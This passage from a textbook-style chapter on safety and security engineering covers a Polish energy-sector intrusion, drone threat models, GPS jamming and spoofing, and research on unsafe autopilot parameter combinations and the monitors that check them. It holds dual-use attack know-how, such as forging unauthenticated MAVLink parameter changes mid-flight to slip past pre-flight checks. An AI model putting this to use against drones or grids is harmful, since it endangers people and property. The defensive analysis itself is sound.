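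The intruders also adapted when an attempt failed. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, they could not get into one protective device at the smaller plant, so they spent about a week exploring the rest of its network. On the day of the attack, they stopped the controllers that ran a steam turbine and a water treatment system. They then changed settings on other equipment to delay repairs, which is a kind of interference that repair crews rarely have to plan for. Plant staff began recovery work at about 7:30 in the morning, while the intruders were still in the network.

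Even so, the intruders achieved little of what they apparently wanted. The farms kept generating electricity, although their grid operators could no longer control them remotely. At the large plant, security software blocked the program meant to destroy the data. The smaller plant's operators, who at first blamed a contractor's mistake, restored it quickly enough that no customer lost heat or electricity. The intruders also made mistakes, including failed connections that CERT Polska attributes to incomplete reconnaissance. Designers need to plan for a capable adversary but don't have to assume it makes no mistakes.

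The attack on the smaller plant depended partly on a configuration fault. A private mobile network, which grid operators use to communicate with remote equipment, let any device on it contact any other. CERT Polska found this setting was common in Poland. Nobody had chosen it to cause harm, but it gave the intruders a route from a wind farm to the plant.

Investigators disagree about who was responsible. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CERT Polska blamed Static Tundra, a group that analysts link to Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos attributed the activity to a different group with moderate confidence. The dispute casts little doubt on the intent, because software written to destroy data, followed by steps to hinder repairs, is hard to explain as an accident.

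### A threat model for the delivery drone

Because adversaries differ so much, security engineers write a threat model, which states the goals, knowledge, access and resources of the adversaries a system is meant to withstand. It is the counterpart of the list of expected faults in a dependability specification. The table gives an example for the delivery drone.

| Adversary | Goal | Knowledge | Access | Resources |
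|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel thief | bring the drone down within reach | routes and times, from watching | radio range of the route | a cheap jammer |
| Angry neighbour | stop flights over the house | whatever is visible from the garden | the garden | a few evenings |
| Extortion gang | ground the fleet until the company pays | public software and stolen documents | the company's network, through the internet | skilled people and several months |
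| Disgruntled engineer | damage the company | the source code and its weak points | permission to change the software | working hours |
| Hostile state | cause injury or panic | potentially all of the above | potentially all of the above | large teams and several years |

The attacker's goal determines which protections matter. Encrypting the radio link between the drone and its ground station makes it harder for the gang to send false commands, but it does not stop the thief's jammer. If the drone's safe state is to land on the spot whenever it loses its satellite signal, jamming that signal brings the drone down and the thief gets the parcel. A designer who considers only breakdowns could easily choose that behaviour, since landing promptly is often the right response to a broken receiver.

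An adversary's resources are easy to underestimate. For the South China Morning Post's *HK$1 million in damage caused by GPS jamming*, reporters searched one Chinese shopping site in 2018 and found nearly 250 products for jamming or hacking drones, priced from about $14 to $7,000.

A threat model should also specify what the adversary cannot do, because no design could withstand an adversary without limits. Anderson and Needham let their opponent read, change and redirect any message, but not decrypt one without the key. They admit that giving an opponent control of the whole network may seem extreme, but defend the assumption by citing satellite television companies, whose customers tampered with their decoders at home. The delivery company might decide that it can't afford to withstand a hostile state, and the threat model should record that decision because a regulator or an insurer may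 disagree with it.

A precise threat model can still describe the wrong adversary. Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail* surveyed failures of retail banking systems and concluded that designers had prepared for the wrong threat. They had concentrated on technical attacks such as code-breaking, but most frauds resulted from implementation errors and management failures. Of the adversaries in the table, a drone company is most likely to overlook the disgruntled engineer, because the engineer needs no attack equipment.

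### Malicious logic, intrusion and plain obstruction

Avižienis and colleagues recognize three broad goals behind malicious faults: disrupting a service, accessing confidential information, and improperly modifying the system. They divide these faults into malicious logic and intrusion attempts, and each group contains three of their six malicious fault combinations.

Malicious logic is harmful code or circuitry. Somebody can build it into software or hardware during development, as with a logic bomb, which activates on a certain date or event, or a trapdoor, which gives its author a secret way in. It can also arrive while the system is in use, as viruses and worms do. A firewall doesn't protect against a logic bomb that was in a drone before its first flight, so somebody has to find it by inspecting the code, as they would an accidental mistake.

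An intrusion attempt is an action against a system in use that comes from outside the system, though not necessarily from outside the company. It includes an administrator exceeding their rights. One attack can involve both an intrusion attempt and malicious logic. At the large Polish plant, the intruders first got into the network and then tried to release malicious logic inside it.

Avižienis and colleagues also count physical means such as radiation, heat and power fluctuations as ways of attempting an intrusion. One of their examples is warming a computer's memory with a hairdryer until the resulting errors let somebody past its software protections. Jamming a drone's satellite receiver would probably count too under this definition, but it is more useful to treat such disruption separately from intrusion. Somebody with a jammer doesn't enter the system, read data or change code, so passwords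 and firewalls can't stop them.

Physical obstruction requires even less, since a robotaxi stops, as it should, when somebody stands in front of it. This case is hard to classify in the taxonomy because an external fault usually needs a vulnerability to do harm, and stopping for a person is correct behaviour. The specification was arguably incomplete because it did not cover people who refuse to move. Even so, the company can't remove the weakness by making the car drive on, so it has to limit the consequences, for instance by letting remote staff reverse the car or by calling the police.

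### Jamming and spoofing

Satellite-navigation signals are very faint by the time they reach the ground. Jamming drowns them out with a stronger signal on the same frequency. Spoofing imitates them, so that the receiver calculates a false position or time.

In the 2004 taxonomy's terms, jamming tends to cause a halt failure, in which the positioning service stops, and spoofing causes a content failure, in which the service continues but gives wrong information. A halt is usually easier to notice, and a drone whose receiver reports no position can switch to other sensors or enter a safe state. If the receiver reports a false position instead, the drone may have no such warning.

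The control loop turns a false position into real movement. Let $x$ be the drone's true position along one axis, $r$ the position it should hold and $b$ the error that the spoofer introduces. If the estimator accepts the false signal, then

$$\hat{x} = x + b$$

The controller moves the drone until $\hat{x} = r$, which leaves it at $x = r - b$. If the false signal makes the drone appear 30 metres too far east, the controller moves it 30 metres west of its route while the ground station shows it on course. A faulty sensor can have the same effect, but its error depends on the fault, whereas a spoofer can steer the drone by choosing $b$ and continually changing it.

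The best figures on how often satellite navigation fails come from crewed aircraft. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, found 28.1 losses of GPS signal per 1,000 flights in its flight data for 2021, 39.9 in 2023 and 56.1 in 2024. The provisional figure for 2025 is 57.1, about double the 2021 rate but only slightly higher than in 2024. These figures include losses from any cause, including natural ones.

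IATA (2025) counted 36,253 reports of interference between January 2023 and September 2024, or 0.77 per 1,000 flights. About 71 per cent concerned jamming and the rest spoofing. The rate of recorded signal losses in those years was at least 50 times as high. Some losses may have had innocent causes, and some crews may not have filed reports, so neither figure measures deliberate interference directly. According to Aviación al Día (2026), IATA's safety report for 2025 showed that reported jamming had risen 67 per cent since 2023 and reported spoofing 193 per cent.

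Interference also occurs outside war zones. *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands* (Noëth, 2026) describes a disruption on 9 November 2026 over the Netherlands and nearby airspace. In the same month, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* that cyberattacks on aviation communications, including spoofing and jamming, had delayed flights and put airport safety at risk.

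### Hong Kong, 2018

Small drones also depend on satellite signals. In a well-known case of suspected jamming, 46 of 100 drones came down during a show over Victoria Harbour for Hong Kong's Wine and Dine Festival, most of them in the water. Unmanned Airspace gives the date as 27 October 2018. Nobody was hurt, and the damage came to at least HK$1 million (about $127,500).

According to South China Morning Post's *Drone display at Hong Kong Wine & Dine Festival cancelled*, the head of the city's tourism board, which organized the event, said that the police had ruled out computer hacking after an initial investigation and concluded that someone had jammed the GPS signal. Coconuts' *Police investigate after 40 drones plunge into Victoria Harbour during light show* reports that another official at the board said the drone company had detected a strong radio signal one minute before the performance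 and that it did not come from the nearby concert stage, but that it was unclear whether anyone had acted maliciously.

Outside experts disagreed about the cause, and one gave two different explanations. Rex Ngan, who founded a local drone association, told a broadcaster that mobile phone networks might be responsible and that he doubted anyone had ruined the show on purpose. But he told the South China Morning Post that somebody had probably stood by the harbour and pointed a device at the drones. *Hong Kong Drone Light Show Goes Wrong* (Smith, 2018) reports further reasons to doubt sabotage. Only some of the drones lost contact, the satellite signal was weak in parts of the harbour, and thousands of spectators had brought devices that might have interfered.

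Many drones stayed up, but this is only weak evidence against jamming. A jammer's signal fades with distance and is blocked by buildings, so it could easily affect half a swarm. Interference from a phone network could do the same. The timing is more informative, because the shows on the two previous evenings had gone well and the strong signal appeared just before the third. This suggests a new source, but not that anyone switched it on to spoil the show.

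Ngan said the drones landed on the water when they detected the interruption. This was safe for the spectators, but it destroyed drones that might have survived if they could have flown home without GPS.

Six years later, ionospheric scintillation disrupted satellite positioning over the same harbour and prevented two drone shows around China's National Day in 2024. Scintillation is a natural disturbance in the upper atmosphere that follows solar activity and makes satellite signals fluctuate. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ10*, a written answer to the city's legislature, says that the operators had tested and rehearsed several times, including on the day, and that nobody can predict such disturbances precisely. Scintillation, a phone mast and a jammer can all produce what appears to be a poor signal at a drone's receiver.

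### Where security begins

Because the source of the signal in Hong Kong is uncertain, it is also unclear who should have prevented the losses. That task would seem to belong to the engineers responsible for reliability if the signal came from a phone mast, but to whoever handles security if it came from a person with a jammer. Three rival criteria are in use for deciding which problems belong to reliability and which to security.

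Under the first criterion, security deals with malicious acts and safety with everything else. The second is based on the direction of harm, so security protects the system from its environment, and safety protects the environment from the system. The third is based on the attribute at stake. Security concerns confidentiality, integrity and availability against unauthorized action, and safety concerns freedom from catastrophic harm. The table applies the criteria to four cases.

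| Case | Malicious intent | Direction of harm | Attribute protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee disables an alarm to save time | not security | depends on whether the employee is part of the system | security, if the employee had no authority to do it |
| Military jamming affects a civil aircraft | depends on whose intent counts | security | security, because positioning becomes unavailable |
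| Untargeted malware reaches a plant | security | security | security |
| Pranksters summon many robotaxis to one street | depends on whether a prank is malicious | security and safety | unclear, because every booking is authorized |

The employee with the alarm made a bad decision without malice, so by the criterion of intent it was not an attack. The criterion of direction is harder to apply. Avižienis and colleagues treat operators as part of the system's environment, so the environment first harms the system. If the plant later catches fire because no alarm sounded, the system harms its environment. The third criterion depends on the site's rules about who may switch off alarms. A lock on the alarm panel would stop both this employee and a saboteur without a key, so the engineer who fits it doesn't need to know which of them will try to switch off the alarm.

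Military jamming is a difficult case because the jammer intends harm, but not to the aircraft. An army that jams satellite signals to stop enemy drones may have no interest in an airliner passing 100 kilometres away. The crew loses its satellite position just as it would in an attack on the aircraft. But the army will not respond if the crew switches to another means of navigation, whereas somebody who wanted to mislead the aircraft might try to interfere with that too. For the airline, stray jamming is therefore more like bad weather that is common in certain regions than an attack.

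Untargeted malware is the only case where all three criteria agree, even though it lacks part of what makes an adversary dangerous. Its author wrote it to do harm but may never have heard of the plant, so nobody has studied the turbines or timed an attack for the coldest night of the year. It can still spread to every computer with the same flaw, so the plant's spare computer may fail together with the main one.

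The pranksters are the opposite case. They may only want a funny video, and each of them makes a valid booking. Avižienis and colleagues define the availability part of security as availability for authorized actions, and these bookings are authorized. Yet other customers can't get a car, and the blocked street may delay an ambulance. The pranksters also choose the place and time, combine dozens of requests that would almost never coincide by chance, and can repeat the prank.

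Disagreements of this kind led Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010), in *The SEMA referential framework*, to review the existing definitions of safety and security. SEMA takes its name from the two criteria it combines, direction (system or environment) and intent (malicious or accidental). It is meant to make people state which meaning they intend, without declaring one of them correct. Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet applied it to power grids, nuclear power, and telecommunications and data networks, and found inconsistencies and overlaps between the definitions in use.

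Grid engineers often use "security" to mean a grid's ability to survive the sudden loss of a line or a generator, whatever the cause. Nuclear plant staff usually use it to mean protection against theft and sabotage. If the two groups discuss a reactor's connection to the grid, they may overlook a risk because each assumes the other has dealt with it.

SEMA is most helpful when a case has several stages. In the robotaxi case, it separates harm to the service from harm to the street, and in the alarm case, it requires the analyst to decide whether the employee is inside the system. It is less helpful for military jamming, because its distinction between malicious and accidental does not clearly cover an attack on somebody else.

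Police and courts naturally look at intent, because they have to decide whether anyone deserves punishment. For an engineer choosing defences, it is often more useful to ask whether somebody is choosing inputs with this particular system in mind. The pranksters and the saboteurs both meet this test, so a robotaxi company should expect pranksters to find a way around a simple limit on bookings per street. The airline affected by stray jamming can plan much as it would for a natural loss of signal, with a second means of navigation that does not depend on satellites.

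## Unsafe drone settings as accident and as attack

A pilot can crash a drone by choosing bad settings, and so can an intruder who changes them without the pilot's knowledge. Autopilot programs have many settings because the same software has to fly many kinds of vehicle. *RVFUZZER* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2019) counted 247 adjustable control parameters in ArduPilot. Developers publish a permitted range for each parameter, and the software should reject any value outside it.

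This protection fails if the software does not enforce the range, or if the range is wrong. Kim and colleagues called a wrong range a "range specification bug". It is a specification fault, because even a program that enforces the range correctly would accept the dangerous value. An operator can therefore follow the manual, keep every parameter within its range, and still lose the drone.

### A textbook example

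ArduPilot and PX4 both steer with PID controllers, which add up three terms to get each command $u$:

$$u = K_p\,e + K_i \int_0^t e\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de}{dt}$$

Here $e$ is the error, the distance between where the drone should be and where it is. The proportional term pushes harder the further away the drone is. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing, so it acts as a brake. The integral term adds up past errors, which lets the controller overcome a steady push such as wind. The gains $K_p$, $K_i$ and $K_d$ set the strength of each term.

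The simplest moving object to control in this way is a double integrator, whose acceleration equals the command, like a puck on frictionless ice. If the target stays still, then $\ddot{e} = -u$. Differentiating once removes the integral and gives

$$\dddot{e} + K_d\,\ddot{e} + K_p\,\dot{e} + K_i\,e = 0$$

with the characteristic polynomial $s^3 + K_d s^2 + K_p s + K_i$. The error dies away only if all three roots of this polynomial have negative real parts. The Routh–Hurwitz criterion, a standard test in control theory, turns that into conditions on the gains. All three must be positive, and

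$$K_d K_p > K_i$$

This inequality comes from the borderline case, in which the object swings forever at a constant amplitude. That motion corresponds to $s = i\omega$. Substituting this into the polynomial and setting the real and imaginary parts to zero gives $K_d\omega^2 = K_i$ and $\omega^2 = K_p$, so $K_d K_p = K_i$. If $K_i$ is any larger, the integral term, which is still responding to old errors, adds more to each swing than the braking removes.

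| $K_p$ | $K_d$ | $K_i$ | $K_d K_p$ | What the object does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.25 | settles; each swing is about a quarter the size of the last |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.06 | swings ever wider; each swing is about twice the size of the last |

Suppose the manual permits any value from 0.1 to 1 for each gain. A program that checks each gain separately would accept both rows, although the second is unstable. The instability comes from the combination of values. A $K_p$ of 0.2 would be fine with a $K_d$ of 0.6, for example. Picking all three gains at random from the permitted ranges would give a stable result only about 23 per cent of the time.

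Narrower ranges could solve the problem, but they would greatly limit the available settings. If each parameter has its own range, every combination is safe only if the lowest $K_p$ times the lowest $K_d$ exceeds the highest $K_i$. If $K_p$ and $K_d$ can go down to 0.1, $K_i$ has to stay below 0.01, which would also rule out the stable settings in the first row.

### Searching for unsafe combinations

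Real drones are more complicated than a double integrator. *RouthSearch* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly more general condition, $(K_p + a_1)(K_d + a_2) > K_i$, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are constants that describe the vehicle. Both are zero for the double integrator, while air resistance, for example, makes $a_2$ positive. Even this condition leaves out sensor noise, gusts and the demands of particular flight modes, so researchers also have to test settings in a simulator.

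Testing every combination of drone settings would take too long. ArduPilot's documented ranges for one set of three gains contain about six million combinations, and each simulated flight takes hundreds of seconds. Even at 100 seconds per flight, one simulator would need about 19 years to test them all.

Kim and colleagues saved time by assuming that once raising a parameter makes a drone unstable, raising it further will not make it stable again. This let their program find the limit by repeatedly halving the interval. It tested each parameter with all the others at their default values, then with the others at the extremes of their apparently safe ranges. Across ArduPilot and PX4, it found 26 wrong ranges and 63 cases in which the software failed to enforce a range. For one PX4 parameter, the unsafe share of the permitted range rose from 0.4 to 88.1 per cent when other parameters were changed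 from their defaults. One ArduPilot parameter was safe throughout its range in calm air, but about 13 per cent of the range was unsafe in strong wind.

The halving method can miss a range of unsafe values, because if the midpoint is safe, the search skips everything between it and the default. *Control Parameters Considered Harmful* (Han, Ma and colleagues, 2022) reports such a range in ArduPilot and introduces LGDFuzzer, a tool that varies 20 parameters together.

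Han and colleagues trained a neural network on about 308,000 log entries from stable simulated flights to predict a drone's next attitude from its recent motion and its settings. A genetic algorithm then repeatedly mixed and altered combinations of settings, keeping those with the largest predicted deviation. The search used the network instead of simulated flights because the network was much faster. The team then checked the worst candidates in a simulator and confirmed 2,036 of the 2,319 combinations that their tool, LGDFuzzer, had flagged, or 88 per cent. They also verified 106 on real drones. In one of these flights, the drone left its route and kept drifting even after the pilot switched it to landing mode.

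RouthSearch starts from control theory instead of a trained network. For a fixed $K_p$, the theoretical boundary between stable and unstable settings is a straight line on a chart of $K_i$ against $K_d$. The real boundary deviates from that line and can be jagged, so RouthSearch traces it step by step. For each value of $K_d$, it simulates a flight with the current $K_i$. If the flight goes badly, it lowers $K_i$ until one goes well, and if the flight goes well, it raises $K_i$ until one goes badly. It records the last good value, starts from there at the next $K_d$, and repeats the procedure for the next $K_p$. RouthSearch avoids most of the work because it doesn't have to test settings far from the boundary.

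A flight counts as bad if its log shows that the drone broke a rule from the autopilot's documentation. For example, a drone returning home must climb if it is below a set height.

To measure RouthSearch's accuracy, Wang and colleagues spent about 7,000 processor hours testing a grid of settings in eight flight modes. On average, 92.0 per cent of the combinations it marked as unsafe were in fact unsafe, and it missed 15.3 per cent of the unsafe ones. Its miss rate was highest, at 31.2 per cent, in a mode in which the drone flies a zigzag. Some settings in that mode are stable but so sluggish that the drone may not reach its target in time. The Routh–Hurwitz criterion doesn't detect this because it only determines whether an error eventually dies away.

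In 48 hours, RouthSearch found an average of 3,853 unsafe combinations of settings per flight mode, compared with 449 for *PGFUZZ*, a tool that Kim, Ozmen and colleagues (2021) built to find inputs that make an autopilot break its documented rules. Neighbouring combinations usually fail for the same reason, so these counts overstate the number of separate defects.

The search uncovered three flaws in the flight modes themselves. In one, a drone with unstable gains circles its home point and never lands, much as PX4's home-altitude flaw leaves a drone circling a waypoint. ArduPilot begins the landing only when the drone is close enough to home, and its programmers did not account for a drone that never gets that close. All three gains in that test were within their official ranges.

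### How developers responded

ArduPilot's developers acknowledged the landing flaw. They and PX4's developers had given earlier reports a mixed response. In 2019, Kim and colleagues reported 87 new flaws, of which the developers had confirmed eight and patched seven by the time of publication. The 2021 PGFuzz study reported 156 bugs in three autopilots; developers had acknowledged 106 and patched nine. *ConTest* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported 253 cases in which ArduPilot or PX4 failed to check an input properly. Of these, 58 were new, and the vendors acknowledged 54.

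A flaw of this kind takes longer to confirm than an ordinary programming error, because developers have to test it on many vehicles and in many conditions. It is also harder to correct, since narrowing the allowed ranges removes settings that some users need. LGDFuzzer offers a choice of ranges. Of the 28 combinations tested in simulation that fell within one narrow set of ranges, only one was unsafe, compared with 133 of the 236 within a wide set. A company that flies parcels over houses would presumably choose the narrow set, but somebody who needs a drone to fly fast at steep angles might find it unusable.

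### When somebody else can change the settings

In the 2004 terminology, a wrong range is a vulnerability even if every user of the drone is honest, because it lets a bad input do harm. It becomes a security problem when an attacker can supply that input.

For many drones, this is not difficult. Ground stations commonly communicate with them through the MAVLink protocol. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* points out that the protocol's first version cannot verify who sent a message. The second version supports digital signatures, but they are optional and often switched off. Without signatures, somebody within radio range can pose as the ground station.

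Autopilots reject many obviously destructive commands, and monitoring tools can easily spot others, so an attacker may not succeed by simply ordering the motors to stop. A change of settings needs only one ordinary message, with no altered code or false sensor signals. It also looks like an accident. Investigators would find a value inside the published range, and a rogue operator could claim to have followed the manual.

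Changes during flight are particularly dangerous. Of the 2,036 combinations that LGDFuzzer's developers confirmed, ArduPilot rejected 564 before take-off but accepted them once the drone was in the air. The pre-flight check gives some protection to a pilot who adjusts the gains between flights, but an attacker can avoid it by waiting until the drone has left the ground.

*PGFUZZ*'s threat model covers both honest users who set a parameter wrongly and adversaries who do so on purpose. According to *PGFUZZ*, changing parameters alone would let an adversary trigger 77 per cent of the rule violations it found. Wang and colleagues cite a post on ArduPilot's user forum about an honest user's attempt to adjust PID gains, which ended in a "catastrophic crash".

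### A monitor for permitted but harmful commands

Signatures would stop an impostor, but not a disgruntled employee or an intruder who has taken over the ground station. Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, consider such an adversary, who can send correctly formed and authenticated commands. They call an attack stealthy if it uses only commands that the protocol allows. Their examples include unsafe settings and opening a parachute while the drone is climbing.

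Their design places a monitor called DATUM between the radio link and the flight controller. DATUM checks each incoming message against rules about the order of messages, the drone's condition and the relations between parameters. An intruder could bypass the monitor, for instance through a flaw in the drone's network software, so Amorim and colleagues run that software in a separate compartment from the monitor and flight controller. The compartments depend on seL4, a small operating-system core whose designers have mathematically proved that one compartment cannot interfere with another.

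In simulated flights, DATUM detected all three attacks that the team had written rules for. This confirms that the rules worked, but not that DATUM would detect an attack nobody had foreseen. The full design increased the average message delay from 3.4 to 4.1 milliseconds for ArduPilot and from 1.0 to 6.9 milliseconds for PX4, mostly because of the separation. The team judged both increases acceptable, but has not yet tested the design on a physical drone.

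Writing the rules is the difficult part. The team's sample rule limits how fast a drone may pitch (tilt forwards or backwards) to the product of three other settings, each multiplied by an adjustable weight. This rule would not work as written because one of the three settings is zero by default, which would make the limit zero. With positive weights, the limit also rises with the other settings, but Kim and colleagues found in 2019 that high values of two of them require a lower limit. Engineers would have to derive a sound rule from control theory or measure one in a simulator, as RouthSearch does.

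### Which remedy stops what

The table compares remedies for unsafe drone settings according to which of three people might enter them. It covers only harm done through settings, since someone who can send commands may be able to crash the drone in other ways.

| Remedy | Honest operator who makes a mistake | Outsider who forges a command | Rogue operator, or intruder in the ground station |
|---|---|---|---|
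| Separate range for each parameter | stops only values outside the range | same | same |
| Joint check of all related parameters | stops most | stops most, but the outsider can look for gaps | same, if they cannot switch off the check |
| Automated repair in flight | often corrects it in time | unreliable, because the outsider can change the settings again | same |
| Authenticated commands | no effect | stops it | no effect |

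A joint check is the only one of these remedies that addresses the fault itself, so it works against both mistakes and attacks. In the textbook example, it would be one extra line of code that rejects any change unless $K_d K_p > K_i$. The check has to run during flight as well as before take-off.

A check based on RouthSearch's boundary protects less well against an adversary than against a mistake. RouthSearch misses about 15 per cent of unsafe combinations of settings, so the check would stop about 85 per cent of honest mistakes if they were spread evenly over all the unsafe combinations. But an adversary can run the same simulator, find an unsafe combination that the check allows, and use only that one.

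The boundary also depends on the drone's mass. If the mass is $m$ times that of the empty drone, the condition in the textbook example becomes $K_d K_p > m K_i$. Gains of $K_p = 0.4$, $K_d = 0.3$ and $K_i = 0.1$ keep the empty drone stable, because 0.12 is greater than 0.1, but not once a parcel makes it more than 20 per cent heavier. A check done without the parcel's true weight could still approve these gains, either because an operator forgot to enter the weight or because a saboteur entered a false one.

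Some restrictions will also hinder skilled pilots. Amorim and colleagues give the example of a pilot who opens the parachute at a forbidden moment to slow the drone and avoid a head-on crash. DATUM lets engineers loosen its rules for such pilots, but then somebody has to control who may edit the rules.

Automated repair tries to correct unsafe settings after they take effect. *RisConFix* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2025) monitors a drone's flight data for signs of trouble, such as straying more than 10 metres from its route for over ten consecutive readings. When it finds one, it sends a language model the type of problem, the current settings and the official ranges. The model proposes new values, which *RisConFix* uploads to the drone in flight. If the trouble continues, it tries again, up to five times.

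In tests on 1,421 bad ArduPilot configurations, RisConFix repaired 97 per cent with a DeepSeek model, averaging 1.17 attempts per successful repair. With a Qwen model, it repaired 82 per cent and averaged 2.91 attempts. This is an impressive result for accidental misconfigurations, especially as no check will catch every bad combination in advance. But a drone just above the ground may crash before the first repair arrives, and the RisConFix team recommends strict checks before flight.

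RisConFix is much less suitable as a defence against attacks, and its developers did not test it as one. It corrects the settings without removing whoever changed them, so an attacker could send the bad values again after each repair until the program reached its limit of five repairs. It also sends its corrections over MAVLink, which the attacker might be using or jamming. The official ranges in its instructions permit unsafe combinations of settings, so a repair that stays within them may still be unsafe.

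Authentication, by contrast, stops a forged message whatever it contains, including commands that no rule about parameters would cover. It doesn't prevent mistakes, because an authorized operator who mistypes a gain still sends a correctly signed message. If a company only turns on message signing, its own pilots can still crash a drone with permitted settings.

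## Failure probabilities and chosen attacks

The estimate that a settings check would stop about 85 per cent of honest mistakes does not indicate how many attacks it would stop. Reliability engineers have good reason to use such probabilities for parts that wear out or break, but the same calculations can be badly wrong for attacks and design mistakes.

### Failure rates and fault trees

A failure rate, written $\lambda$, is the average number of failures per hour of operation. The simplest assumption is that it stays constant, in which case a part that has worked for a year is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. The probability that the part survives for $t$ hours is then

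$$R(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

and its mean time to failure is $1/\lambda$. A rate of $10^{-4}$ per hour means a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure in one hour and a 63 per cent chance in 10,000 hours.

Critical aircraft systems have a far stricter target of fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this target would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and that each aircraft has many critical systems.

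Nobody can wait to observe failures this rare, so engineers calculate their probability from the failure rates of the parts. A common tool is the fault tree, the subject of the *Fault Tree Handbook* that Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The tree has one unwanted event at the top, such as "the drone loses its position", and branches down to the basic events that could cause it. An OR gate means that any one of the events below it is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them have to happen. For two events $A$ and $B$,

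$$P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B), \qquad P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)$$

where $P(B \mid A)$ is the probability of $B$ given that $A$ has happened. If the events are independent, $A$ makes no difference to $B$, and the AND gate simply multiplies $P(A)$ by $P(B)$.

Even without numbers, a fault tree shows the smallest combinations of basic events that cause the top event, which *An introduction to fault tree analysis* calls minimal cut sets. If a cut set contains only one event, the system has no backup against that event.

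### Two navigation channels

Suppose a drone has two navigation channels, one based on satellite signals and the other on a camera that recognizes the ground. Each fails with probability $p = 10^{-4}$ in any given hour, and the drone loses its position only if both fail. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail in the same hour is $10^{-4} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-8}$.

In practice, the channels may share a battery, a circuit board or a software update. Engineers often allow for this with a beta factor, $\beta$, the share of each channel's failures that come from a cause which disables both. With a beta factor of 5 per cent,

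$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2 = 5 \times 10^{-6} + 9 \times 10^{-9} \approx 5 \times 10^{-6}$$

This is 500 times the first answer, and almost all of it comes from the shared cause. Software can easily raise the beta factor, because two copies of a program contain the same faults. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) identifies software-based components as particularly susceptible to failing together.

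Now add an attack that defeats both channels and has a probability of $10^{-4}$ in an hour.

| How the drone loses both channels | Probability in an hour | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate failures coincide | $9 \times 10^{-9}$ | less than 0.01% |
| One shared cause disables both | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | about 5% |
| An attack defeats both | $10^{-4}$ | about 95% |

If the engineers make each channel ten times as reliable, the total falls by only about 4 per cent. Without the attack, the same improvement would have cut it by 90 per cent.

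The attack's $10^{-4}$ is also less likely to stay constant than a channel's. A channel's figure depends on its parts and on heat, vibration and weather, so it will probably be much the same next year. The attack's figure depends on what the drone is carrying, who lives under its route and how much a jammer costs. It can jump overnight if somebody publishes a working method of attack, even though the drone hasn't changed. An hourly average may also hide a pattern, such as one thief who ignores most of the fleet but attacks every flight over a particular street.

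### From likely to cheap

Security engineers draw attack trees, which look much like fault trees but have an attacker's goal at the top. They usually look for the cheapest or easiest path to that goal. At an OR gate the attacker picks the cheapest branch, and at an AND gate the attacker must pay for every branch. The table gives invented costs for making the drone lose its position.

| Path | What the attacker needs | Cost |
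|---|---|---|
| Disable both sensors | a jammer ($50) AND a light that dazzles the camera ($400) | $450 |
| Use an insider | a bribe for someone at the ground station | $5,000 |
| Use a software flaw | an expert who finds a flaw in the shared autopilot | $20,000 |

The cheapest attack costs $450. If the company protects the camera so well that dazzling it costs $10,000, the cheapest attack becomes the $5,000 bribe, and further spending on the camera is wasted against this attacker.

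Redundancy helps much less in this tree than in the fault tree. With independent failures, the second channel made the loss of position 10,000 times less likely, but it raised the cost for the attacker with the jammer only from $50 to $450. Attackers don't always take the cheapest path, since a cautious gang might pay more to avoid arrest. The tree also contains only the paths the analysts thought of.

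*Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) went further and proposed a theory of security that resembles reliability theory, with the attacker's effort in place of time. A system that nobody attacks can run for decades without a breach, so its hours of operation are a poor measure of its resistance to attack. Effort includes money, time, skill and practice on other systems. It also suits cases where time is hardly relevant. For example, the chance that a bribe works depends on its size, and someone who hides malicious code in a product does nearly all the work before the product goes into use.

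Let $E$ be the effort needed for the next breach. The security function and the hazard rate are

$$R(e) = P(E > e), \qquad h(e) = \frac{f(e)}{R(e)}$$

where $f$ is the probability density of $E$. The hazard rate describes how likely the next unit of effort is to succeed, given that all the earlier effort failed. With these functions, a drone company could say that its ground station has, for example, a 90 per cent chance of withstanding an attacker who spends $10,000. To turn that into breaches per year, it would also have to know how much effort attackers will spend in a year. Littlewood and colleagues kept the two questions apart on purpose, because resistance to a given effort is closer to being a property of the system.

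Littlewood and colleagues were unsure how the hazard rate would change as an attack continued. If the ground station has a four-digit PIN, allows unlimited guesses, and all 10,000 PINs are equally likely, the first guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, but after 9,000 failures the next has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Each failure rules out a PIN, and the attacker could sell the list of wrong guesses. But if many people choose 1234, a sensible attacker tries it first, and the chance of success drops once the best guesses have failed. Littlewood and colleagues thought the two effects might cancel out and leave a roughly constant hazard rate, but they had no data. They also asked whether a hundred attackers who each spend a day are as dangerous as one who spends a hundred days. They doubted it, though the simplest formula treats the two cases as equal.

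*Towards operational measures of computer security* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1995) reports two follow-up experiments on the problems of measuring effort and reward. This work had not produced a standard measure by 2004, when Avižienis and colleagues left measures out of their taxonomy because they saw no consensus on them.

### The case against giving attacks a probability

Many engineers object to putting an attack into a fault tree at all. Their argument has four steps:

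1. A failure probability holds only for particular conditions of use, which have to stay roughly the same.
2. Attackers choose inputs and moments for their effect, so ordinary use does not supply those conditions.
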